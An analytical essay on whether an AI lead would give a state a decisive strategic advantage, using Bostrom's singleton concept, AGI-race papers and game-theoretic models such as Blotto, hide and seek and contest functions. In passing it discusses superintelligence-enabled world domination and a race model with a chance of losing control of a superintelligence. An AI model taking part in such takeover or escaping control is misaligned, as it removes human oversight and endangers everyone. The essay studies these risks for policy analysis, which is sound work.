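# Does an AI advantage decide a strategic contest, or only improve the odds?

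## What would make an AI advantage decisive?

States, above all the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to economic and military use. Many who write about this competition assume that a large enough lead would settle it for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Other analysts agree that AI will matter a great deal in war, but they think a lead would improve the odds and doubt that it would let anyone dictate terms.

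A government that believed an AI advantage guaranteed victory would act differently from one that believed it only improved the odds. Suppose a state could enlarge its territory by a tenth through war, but would lose all of it if defeated. If victory were certain, the war would be worth fighting, at least for a ruler who ignored the dead. At a 70% chance of victory, the expected gain is 7% of the state's territory and the expected loss is 30%. The chance of victory has to reach about 91% before the expected gain matches the expected loss. The stakes come from Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas, which uses them to help explain why hostile powers so often leave each other alone.

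An actor's certainty of winning also affects when it moves. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that an actor who knew it could dominate the world with near-certainty would want to move at the first opportunity, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up. An actor with a 70% chance of success has more reason to wait and improve its position, or to bargain.

### Bostrom's term and a narrower test

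Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which means a lead large enough to take lasting control over all rivals. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this advantage as the finishing line that makes it meaningful to talk of an AI race. Without a finishing line, the losers may catch up in time, as with gross domestic product, which people don't describe as a race.

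The holder of a decisive AI advantage could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He based that opinion partly on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, so it is not a forecast that one country will use AI to seize the world.

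A project could gain a decisive advantage and not use it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists whether a project will gain the advantage and whether it will then create a singleton as separate questions. The usual illustration is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, argued for preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one. It is also unclear whether the monopoly was decisive. A commenter on KatjaGrace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities.

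Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to apply to particular weapons or plans, and changes it in two ways. Instead of world government, he requires that the actor be able to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues, which is easier to check. He argues that anyone who can do this will eventually dominate. He also includes willingness, which Bostrom had treated separately, so the actor needs both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to use it. A bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group with immune members, but not to a democracy, which would never release it. An enforceable treaty that placed all advanced AI under one international project could meet this definition without a war.

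It is debatable whether the definition should include political will. A rival's defence planners have to consider what a state could do, since its government may change its mind or be replaced. But Pimpale's version makes it easier than Bostrom's to see that political will depends on the odds. Leaders who would use a method certain to work may refuse one that works seven times in ten. Neither Pimpale nor Bostrom states a probability. "Sufficient to enable" could mean a guarantee or a very good chance, and much of the later argument depends on which a writer means.

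Whether an AI advantage is decisive also depends on what rivals can do. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the dominant power may have to be safe from both present and future attacks.

### Operations, wars and lasting control

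People use "winning" for at least three achievements. An operation succeeds when a force achieves its aim, such as disabling an air-defence network. A state wins a war when its enemy stops fighting on terms the state can accept. Lasting political control also requires the defeated to keep complying for years without rebuilding the means to resist. Only lasting control over every rival on Earth amounts to what Bostrom described.

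In Afghanistan in 2001, American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within weeks, but the Taliban retook the city in August 2021. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, groups this war with Vietnam and Iraq as cases where the United States was more powerful by every measure and still could not secure the political result it wanted. Iraq fits less neatly, since Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003 and never returned, but the general point holds that a state can become "merely much more powerful" than its opponent and still fail to subjugate it.

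The chance of lasting control can therefore be low even when each step has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that an opening operation has a 95% chance of success, that success there gives an 80% chance of winning the war, and that victory gives a 50% chance of lasting control. The chance of lasting control by this route is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. If an analyst reports a "95% chance of success" for that campaign, readers may be badly misled about the war, because the figure covers only the opening operation.

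Mateusz's most ambitious grade of advantage is the power to impose one's values on other countries without doing unacceptable moral harm. His extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, with stone-age technology, have violently repelled attempts at contact. The example is weak evidence about raw power, because any modern army could occupy the island, and Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. It is better evidence about will, since a technological gap of thousands of years has not produced control because nobody is prepared to do what control would require.

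### A penalty kick as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. In a football penalty kick, the players are the kicker and the goalkeeper. Suppose the kicker can shoot left or right, and the keeper must commit to a dive before seeing where the ball is going. Suppose also that the kicker scores 90% of the time when the keeper dives the wrong way, and 60% when the keeper dives the right way.

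A kicker who always shoots left will soon face keepers who always dive left, and will score 60%. He can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict the choice. If he shoots to each side half the time, the keeper guesses correctly half the time wherever he dives, and the kicker scores 75%. The keeper can hold the kicker to 75% by mixing in the same proportions. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies an equilibrium. The 75% is the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself in a two-player game of pure conflict, however well the other plays. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game with a finite list of actions has a value.

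Rivalry between states is rarely pure conflict, because both sides can end up worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The middle column below shows the payoffs they assign to one side. The right-hand column shows those payoffs recalculated on the assumption that a lone racer achieves domination only 70% of the time, and that the two sides' outcomes are swapped the other 30%.

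| What happens | Payoff if a lone racer always wins | Payoff if a lone racer wins 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 1.2 |

When a lone racer always wins, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a lone racer wins only 70% of the time, racing is still better against a rival who races (a payoff of 2 against 1.2), but holding back is better against a rival who holds back (3 against 2.8). This creates two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does, and a good deal depends on what each side expects of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers means much. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back when a lone racer's chance of winning falls below 75%, but that threshold would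 differ with other payoffs.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A forecaster may give a side a 70% chance for three different reasons, and a penalty kick can involve all of them. The kicker may choose where to shoot at random, the ball may hit the post and bounce either way, or the keeper may not know something that someone else does, such as that this kicker nearly always shoots left when tired.

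Better AI helps most directly by filling in missing information. Much of what a commander does not know can already be found in satellite images, intercepted signals or shipping records, so a system that extracts more from the same data reduces that ignorance without any other change. AI cannot predict an opponent's properly random choice, because there is no fact to discover until the opponent makes it. But people who try to be unpredictable tend to fall into patterns, which AI can exploit. The usual protection against chance is margin, such as firing three missiles at a target that one would probably destroy. AI can help plan that margin, but factories still have to build the extra missiles.

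Even if the keeper guessed correctly every time, the kicker's scoring rate would fall only from 75% to 60%, because a keeper who knows where a good shot is going often still can't reach it.

The kind of uncertainty behind a forecast also matters. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 70% chance of success because she does not know whether the enemy has moved its aircraft. Better intelligence will push her estimate towards 100% or much lower, depending on where the aircraft are. But if her estimate is 70% because the opponent randomises well, better intelligence will barely change it.

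AI may also make it harder for a state to know whether it is ahead, even if it reveals much more about the enemy's positions. Rendall and his co-authors observe that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. One of them might enter a confrontation unaware that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both could then go to war thinking their chances were good.

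### Who expects a decisive lead

The camps disagree most sharply about nuclear weapons. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. If enough of that state's weapons would survive the attack, the attacker can expect destruction in return. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes this as the balance that kept the Cold War superpowers from total war.

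Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Bostrom's position is more conditional. According to KatjaGrace, he holds that a project gains a decisive advantage if its lead over competitors grows large enough, and that faster progress near the end would widen the lead. She reports that the leading projects in his historical examples were ahead by a few months to a few years.

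Her summary includes an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea of a laboratory taking over the world, but a weaker one to a superpower doing so, because a state that already produced a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its own output to match everyone else combined.

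The phrase "robust military superiority", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does not seem equivalent to Bostrom's term, although Mateusz, who quotes it, considers it so. Military superiority is an advantage in war, and Amodei couples it with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support a coalition of democracies. A coalition certain of controlling everyone by force would have less need to offer benefits in exchange for support.

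In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), as Pimpale summarises it, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a decisive advantage is possible in theory but argue against pursuing it, because rivals who believed in it would have strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme first. Their argument holds even if domination is unlikely, as long as rivals find the prospect credible enough to act on.

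Pimpale contends in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could upset the balance of mutual destruction. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the same possibility in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview for 80,000 Hours. They say that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". On their account, an AI lead would be decisive only if it gave a state the means to undermine deterrence, and they treat whether it will as an open question.

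Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the lead would be large enough. They grant that very advanced AI would plausibly dominate competitors who had only today's systems, but they doubt that any single step in capability would suffice. Even if AI at level 30 could overwhelm a rival at level 15, it might not be able to overwhelm one at level 29, and they expect theft and sabotage to keep rivals close.

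The political scientist James Fearon is even more sceptical about the nuclear case. According to Rendall and his co-authors, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find and destroy a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They reply that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent might resemble gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against ruling out domination, but it gives a government no better reason to count on achieving it.

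## Can the stronger side be sure of winning when choices are hidden?

Nobody can say in detail what a superintelligence would do, but in some games we can work out how well it could do. The simplest is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal the coins together. Even keeps both coins if they match, and Odd keeps both if they don't.

Suppose Odd tosses her coin instead of choosing a side. If Even shows heads with probability p, the coins match with probability p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½, which is ½ whatever p is. Even may have studied every game Odd has ever played and have a perfect model of her mind, but he could learn only that she is about to toss a coin, which doesn't help him improve his chance of a match.

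The coin keeps Odd safe, but it also prevents her from exploiting a predictable opponent. If her opponent shows heads every time, she still wins only half the games, while an attentive player would soon win them all. But if she stops using the coin and shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices will match her 60% of the time.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose Odd has to announce her strategy before Even picks his. If she can only announce "heads" or "tails", she loses every game, because Even can match her choice. If she can announce a mixed strategy and keep the result of each toss secret, going first does not hurt her, because knowing that she plays "half and half" does not help Even. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this result to every two-player game of pure conflict with a finite list of actions. In any such game, the best average a player can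 secure by announcing a mixed strategy first equals what that player would get if the opponent had to announce first. This number is called the value of the game.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) compares an equilibrium strategy to a controller that engineers design to keep a machine within limits under the worst possible disturbance. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy doesn't have to predict the opponent, because the strategy's worst-case guarantee holds against every opponent, including far cleverer ones.

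The guarantee applies only to the average result, and a single game of matching pennies still ends in a win or a loss. The value of the game can also be poor for one side. In the penalty kick example, a goalkeeper who mixes perfectly still concedes a goal on 75% of kicks. In a war, where both sides stand to lose, the enemy may also be unable or unwilling to impose the worst case that a state's mixed strategy guards against.

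### Hide and seek

Matching pennies is a fair game, but contests between states seldom are. Suppose a target hides in one of n places and a searcher can check k of them before the target gets away. If the target picks its place uniformly at random, the searcher finds it with probability k/n, whichever k places it checks. If the searcher also picks uniformly at random, it checks any given place with probability k/n, so the target cannot improve its chances by choosing differently. The value of the game is therefore k/n. With ten places and four checks, the searcher succeeds 40% of the time.

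Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, trace games of this kind to a 1953 paper by von Neumann. Their examples are police searching warehouses for drugs and auditors looking for a rigged polling station. The military cases are submarines and mobile missiles. In all of them, the searcher can check the right place and still miss the target. If the searcher checks k of n locations and each check detects a target that is there with probability d, the chance of success falls from k/n to d × k/n. Checking four of ten locations with 90% detection therefore succeeds 36% of the time.

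Better AI can raise k by reading satellite images faster, so that the same analysts clear more places before the deadline, and it can raise d by picking out camouflage. The searcher is certain of success only when k equals n and d equals 1, meaning that he searches every place and overlooks nothing.

Inspections rarely work equally well everywhere, and a hider who knows this will exploit it. Bahamondes and Dahan mention that drug-sniffing dogs work better in some warehouses than in others. Suppose there are ten hiding places. In nine of them, an inspection finds a hider who is there 95% of the time, but in the tenth, a cave, it finds him only 50% of the time. If the searcher has five inspections, the hider should use the cave about 17% of the time and each of the other places about 9%, and the searcher will find him in about 44% of games. Always hiding in the cave would be a mistake, because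 the searcher would inspect it every time and find him in half of games.

With six inspections, the searcher can check the cave every time and still visit the other places often enough that the hider would be no safer there. He then succeeds in 50% of games. More inspections, even all ten, don't raise that rate, because the hider can stay in the cave. Beyond six, only a better sensor for the cave would help. If the sensor worked as well there as elsewhere, ten inspections would succeed 95% of the time. An AI system that improved the average detection rate, but not the rate at the worst place, might therefore help very little against a well-informed opponent.

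A searcher with more time can look again. If he overlooks the target one time in ten, and each miss is independent of the last, two looks at the right place find it 99% of the time and three find it 99.9%. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) covers such searches, in which the searcher may have to visit a place many times. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023), the searcher also keeps looking until he finds the target, and the two sides compete over how long that takes. A target that stays put under an endless search can only delay being found. In practice, a target can escape if the search has a deadline, if the target can move between looks, or if its disguise defeats the second look for the same reason as the first.

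An attacker who has to find every target is less likely to succeed when there are more of them. An attacker with perfect sensors who checks nine places out of ten will find a single target 90% of the time. If five targets are in five different places, he will find them all only when the place he skipped is empty, which is half the time.

### Colonel Blotto

Hidden choices also protect a weaker side that has to divide its forces. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders split their troops among several battlefields without knowing how the other has split theirs. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921. Two RAND Corporation researchers named it in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, and their solution for two battlefields remained the state of the art for over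 fifty years, according to Paarporn and Marden. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and three or more fields of equal value.

Both sides need to be unpredictable. Suppose the stronger side has 100 battalions, the weaker side has 50, and there are ten fields. If the stronger side spreads its troops evenly, ten to a field, the weaker side can send 12 to each of four fields and win 40% of the fields with a third of all the troops. If the weaker side spreads evenly, five to a field, the stronger side can send six to every field and win them all with 40 battalions to spare.

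In Roberson's solution, the stronger side varies its force on each field between 0 and 20 battalions, with every level equally likely. If the weaker side sends 10 battalions to a field, it wins there half the time, and if it sends 5, it wins a quarter of the time. Each battalion adds five percentage points to the chance of winning a field, up to 20 battalions per field. The weaker side's 50 battalions therefore win 2.5 fields on average, however it divides them within that limit. The hard part of the proof was to show that the stronger side can draw all ten numbers at random this way while keeping their total to no more than 100.

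The weaker side's best reply is to leave each field empty half the time and otherwise vary its force there between 0 and 20. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. People seem to find this strategy without being taught the mathematics. In laboratory games in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), players with fewer resources left a changing set of fields empty, while players with more resources sent something to every field.

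In general, the weaker side's expected share of the fields is half the ratio of its forces to the stronger side's. At 2 to 1, the weaker side expects 25% and the stronger side 75%. This rule holds when the ratio is above 2/n, where n is the number of fields, so at 2 to 1 there must be more than four fields. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) gives a different formula for more lopsided forces, up to a lead of n − 1 to 1. By that formula, a 2 to 1 advantage still yields 75% on four fields, but about 78% on three.

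Once the stronger side has n times the forces of the weaker, it can match the enemy's entire army on every field at once. It then wins every field (if ties go to the stronger side) without needing to randomise or keep its plans secret. The table gives the stronger side's average share of ten fields. The right-hand column comes from a version that Kovenock and Roberson credit to Friedman (1958), in which each side's chance of taking a field equals its share of the troops on it, so the larger force doesn't always win.

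| Stronger side's advantage in forces | Average share if the larger force always wins | Average share if chance plays a part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 to 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 9 to 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 to 1 | 100% | 91% |

The jump to certainty at 10 to 1 depends on the assumption that a slightly larger force always wins. If chance affects the battles, no finite advantage makes victory certain. The weaker side then does better at every unequal ratio in the table, and both commanders can safely spread their troops evenly.

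Real battlefields also differ in value, and *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) notes that the game with such battlefields and unequal forces remains unsolved outside some special cases. Ships and battalions come in whole units, and *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) studies the game with this restriction. This version always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies because the number of possible plans is finite. The 75% is best read as a result about an idealised contest and should not be applied to a particular war.

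### A share of fields is not a chance of victory

An average share of 75% of the fields is also a poor guide to who wins the war. A side that took exactly six of eight fields every time would win every war that required a majority and lose every war that required all eight. Kovenock and Roberson describe the majority version as largely an open question when the larger force on a field always wins it. The solved cases have three fields and evenly matched sides, so they are little help in studying an advantage.

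They also model contests in which one side must hold every target. A power grid, for example, may fail if an attacker disables any one of its parts, so the defender has to protect them all. In their model, each side can buy as much force as it likes, and the larger force wins at each target. Suppose there are ten targets and the defender values keeping the grid up twenty times as highly as the attacker values bringing it down. Their formulas then imply that the attacker does nothing half the time and otherwise strikes one target, chosen at random, with a force of unpredictable size. The defender guards all ten, but half of the attacks succeed, so the grid goes down in a quarter of cases.

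A state that wanted lasting control over all its rivals would be in something like this defender's position, since one rival that escaped and rebuilt could end that control. The comparison is loose because a state that had already disarmed its rivals would face much weaker attacks than the model allows. Still, an advantage that wins most of the fields may fall well short of what lasting control requires.

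### How the weaker side loses its protection

Randomising protects a side only if it knows which game it is playing. Suppose a government spreads its targets evenly among ten hiding places that seem equally good, but the enemy has secretly learned to see through the roofs of only five. The government will lose half its targets, when it could have kept them all by using the other five. The enemy has good reason to encourage this mistake, and either side can use this kind of deception.

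The weaker side also has to randomise well. Generating random choices is easy, and the programs that play poker and Stratego at expert level do it routinely, but following those choices is probably harder. If a random choice sends a missile launcher into a swamp, its commander may take a dry road instead, and an enemy who has watched enough launchers will learn to look for them on dry roads.

Keeping a choice secret matters as much as making it at random, because an enemy can spy on a choice that has already been made. If Even sees Odd's coin in one game out of five, he wins all of those games and half of the rest, or 60% in total. In hide and seek with ten hiding places, a searcher with four perfect checks has a 40% chance of finding the hider, but is certain to succeed if a leak rules out six of the places. Leaks can also help the hider. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the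 Seeker's Route* (2026), the hider sees the first part of the seeker's route, which may rule out some of the routes the seeker was choosing among.

A technological lead is most dangerous to the weaker side when it changes the game in one of these ways. A sensor that sees through roofs, for example, helps the searcher a great deal because it takes away some of the target's options. A better algorithm for choosing where to search doesn't help if the target hides evenly at random among equally good places.

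In the Blotto game, the weaker side survives because the stronger side has to divide its forces. Kovenock and Roberson consider a case where one side can buy a technology that adds the same strength to every field at once, such as a new weapons system or a high-tech command centre. Military software fits this description fairly well because it costs little to copy, although the computers that run it are expensive. In their example, the two sides are otherwise equal and pay for whatever forces they use. The side with the technology comes out ahead by exactly what it saves over buying the same strength field by field, and its rival gains nothing on average. The rival still fights some of the time and wins some of the fields.

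When each side has a fixed stock of forces, the change can be more drastic. A side with a 2 to 1 advantage on ten fields wins 75% of them on average. If AI made each of its battalions worth five of the enemy's, its effective advantage would be 10 to 1, and it would win all ten fields.

The weaker side may be able to regain a chance of winning some battlefields by opening new ones. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which both sides can do this before the fighting starts. A sufficiently weak side does so to spread the enemy more thinly, and the stronger side never does. If a side outnumbered 10 to 1 could turn ten fields into twenty, it would go from winning none to winning one on average. The enemy will ignore new fields that don't matter to it. A guerrilla movement that can threaten pipelines, embassies and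 elections has more ways to open fields that matter than an army defending a single city.

### What a mixed equilibrium proves

Mixed equilibria show that no amount of intelligence can guarantee a win in every contest. In matching pennies, a person who chooses by flipping a fair coin will win half the games on average against any AI, however intelligent, as long as the coin stays hidden.

But a mixed equilibrium puts no useful limit on how one-sided a contest can become. If a searcher with perfect sensors can check 999 of 1,000 places, he will find a lone target 99.9% of the time, even if his opponent randomises flawlessly. The remaining uncertainty would be little comfort to the opponent. Whether an AI lead could produce odds like that depends on things the minimax theorem takes as given: how many hiding places remain, how well the sensors work at the hardest places to search, and how many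 forces each side can field.

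## How much does a lead raise the chance of winning?

Economists describe the link between a lead and the odds with a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' efforts or strengths into each side's probability of winning. Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980, in work on interest groups that spend money competing for government favours. If one side has strength x and its rival has strength y, the side with strength x wins with probability

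p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The decisiveness parameter, r, sets how sharply a given lead raises the probability of winning. When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength.

| Decisiveness (r) | 10% stronger | 2 to 1 lead | 10 to 1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls this parameter, r, a crucial determinant of the outcome, and the dispute over AI is partly about how large r is. Two analysts could agree that AI makes one state twice as strong as its rival, yet one could put its chance of winning a war at 59% and the other at 97% because they assume different values of r. A 2 to 1 lead gives a 99% chance of winning if r is about 6.6. If r is 1, the same chance requires a lead of 99 to 1. Writers who call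 an AI lead decisive seldom say whether they expect an enormous lead or a contest in which a modest one is enough.

### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a formula that depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k, like r in the ratio formula, sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. Suppose 100 battalions face 50 and k is 0.04. The larger army has an 88% chance of winning. If both sides then receive 1,000 more battalions, its chance stays at 88% because it is still 50 ahead. Under the ratio formula with an r of 1, those reinforcements would cut its chance from 67% to 51%.

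People describe AI leads both as ratios, such as ten times the computing power, and as differences, such as six months of progress. Putting the logarithms of the strengths into the difference formula turns it into the ratio formula, with k in place of r. The conversion fails only when one side has zero strength, because zero has no logarithm, and that is where the two formulas disagree most.

Under the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything. Peace between two unarmed states can't last, since the smallest force would raise its owner's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference formula, a small force brings only a small gain, so two states may both stay unarmed. A weak state may also submit without losing everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about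 66, while the second spends nothing and keeps nearly 7% of the prize. He reasons that even an unopposed conqueror finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited idealised combat, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He preferred the difference formula when the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winning side tires. If AI could find every refuge and direct machines that don't tire, real wars would be closer to his idealised case.

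### When both sides choose how hard to fight

The table above takes each side's strength as given, but a weaker state can sometimes compensate by trying harder. The standard model of this is the all-pay auction, in which both sides bid for a prize, the higher bidder wins, and both pay what they bid. Research races and wars are similar, since the loser doesn't get its money back. The all-pay auction is the limit of Tullock's contest as r goes to infinity, where the greater effort always wins.

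*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) derives the equilibria of a contest in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays its bid. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one state and 50 to its rival. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If the rival bids 30, the state will bid 31, but if the rival then drops out, the state would do better to bid almost nothing. In equilibrium, both choose their bids at random. The state bids between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. Its rival bids nothing half the time and otherwise chooses its bid the same way. The rival wins half the contests in which it bids, or a quarter of all contests, so the state that values the prize twice as much wins 75% of the time.

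This is the same 75% as in the Blotto game with a 2 to 1 advantage, and the bids follow the same pattern as the forces on each battlefield. Baye and his co-authors point out that differences in value can also represent differences in ability. A state whose AI halves the cost of each unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize twice as much, so its chance of winning is also 75%, even though r is infinite. The chance rises to 95% at 10 to 1 and 99.5% at 100 to 1, but no finite advantage of this kind makes victory certain.

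A known advantage also discourages the weaker side, which spends less as the gap widens. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, found that this can reverse when neither side knows exactly how much the other values the prize. If two evenly matched rivals are even slightly unsure of this, giving one of them a small advantage makes both spend more. Governments can't measure AI capabilities well, so a narrow lead may cause a rival to spend more rather than less.

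### Being better and being ahead

A head start is an advantage that one side holds before a contest begins and that its rival must make up to win. Suppose two states both value a prize at 100, and one starts with the equivalent of a bid of 50. Its rival has to spend more than 50 to have any chance. In equilibrium, each state spends nothing half the time. When they do spend, the leader spends between 0 and 50 and the rival between 50 and 100. Overall, the leader wins 62.5% of the time. With a head start of 90, it wins about 90% of the time. With a head start of more than 100, it always wins, because the rival would have to spend more than the prize is worth to catch up.

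Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, found that head starts and differing valuations have substantially different strategic effects. One difference is that a state that values the prize more has reason to outspend its rival, while a head start lets a state spend less than its rival. In the examples above, the state that valued the prize twice as much spent 25 on average and its rival 12.5. By the formulas in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), a leader with a head start of 50 spends only 12.5 on average, and its rival spends 37.5.

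People don't follow these formulas closely. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* reports an experiment in which larger head starts reduced later bids, but small ones didn't seem to. Players also tended to keep spending because they had already spent a lot, more so when they were behind. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that giving the less able contestant a head start cut the more able one's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. The head start mattered more when the difference in ability was large.

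How large a lead guarantees victory depends on what the rival stands to lose. A lead big enough to decide a trade dispute might not decide a fight over lasting political control, because the rival would do almost anything to keep its independence. The leader could then be certain of winning only if the rival were unable to catch up no matter what it sacrificed.

A head start also tends to matter less as both sides put in more effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) covers formulas that multiply a contestant's effort, add a fixed amount to it, or do both. Under Tullock's formula with r = 1, if both sides put in 100 units of effort, a side whose effort counts double wins 67% of the time, and so does a side with a head start of 100 units. If both sides put in 1,000 units, the doubled side still wins 67% of the time, but the side with the head start wins only 52%. An AI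 lead may include both advantages. Networks that a state has already penetrated are a head start, while software that reduces the effort needed for every later operation is a multiplier. Whether a head start can turn into a multiplier depends on how technological leads grow.

### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use Hirshleifer's difference formula to model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause. Winning means building superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner gains geopolitical supremacy if it keeps control of the superintelligence, so the model doesn't test whether this is true. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a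 prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

The model has four main quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, combining such things as computing power, research progress and GDP. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing the race costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The cost of lost control, C, is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A C of 3 therefore means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), sets how reliably the more capable state wins. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance is

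p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.3 | almost 100% | 95% | 82% |

As σ approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes certain to win. Roussel and his co-authors set σ to 0.1 and 0.2 in their main examples, but don't give Δ a unit. If Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two states' strengths, then r equals 1/σ, so r is 10 or 5 in their examples. Even the more uncertain example, where r is 5, would then be as decisive as the bottom row of the first table.

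A state that races gains the equivalent of 0.15 on the capability scale, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses takes no such risk. Suppose the two states start with equal capability, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, both states will race if C is below about 1.6, whatever each expects the other to do ("Preemption"). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does ("Trust"). If C is above 8.9, both pause regardless ("Safe Harmony").

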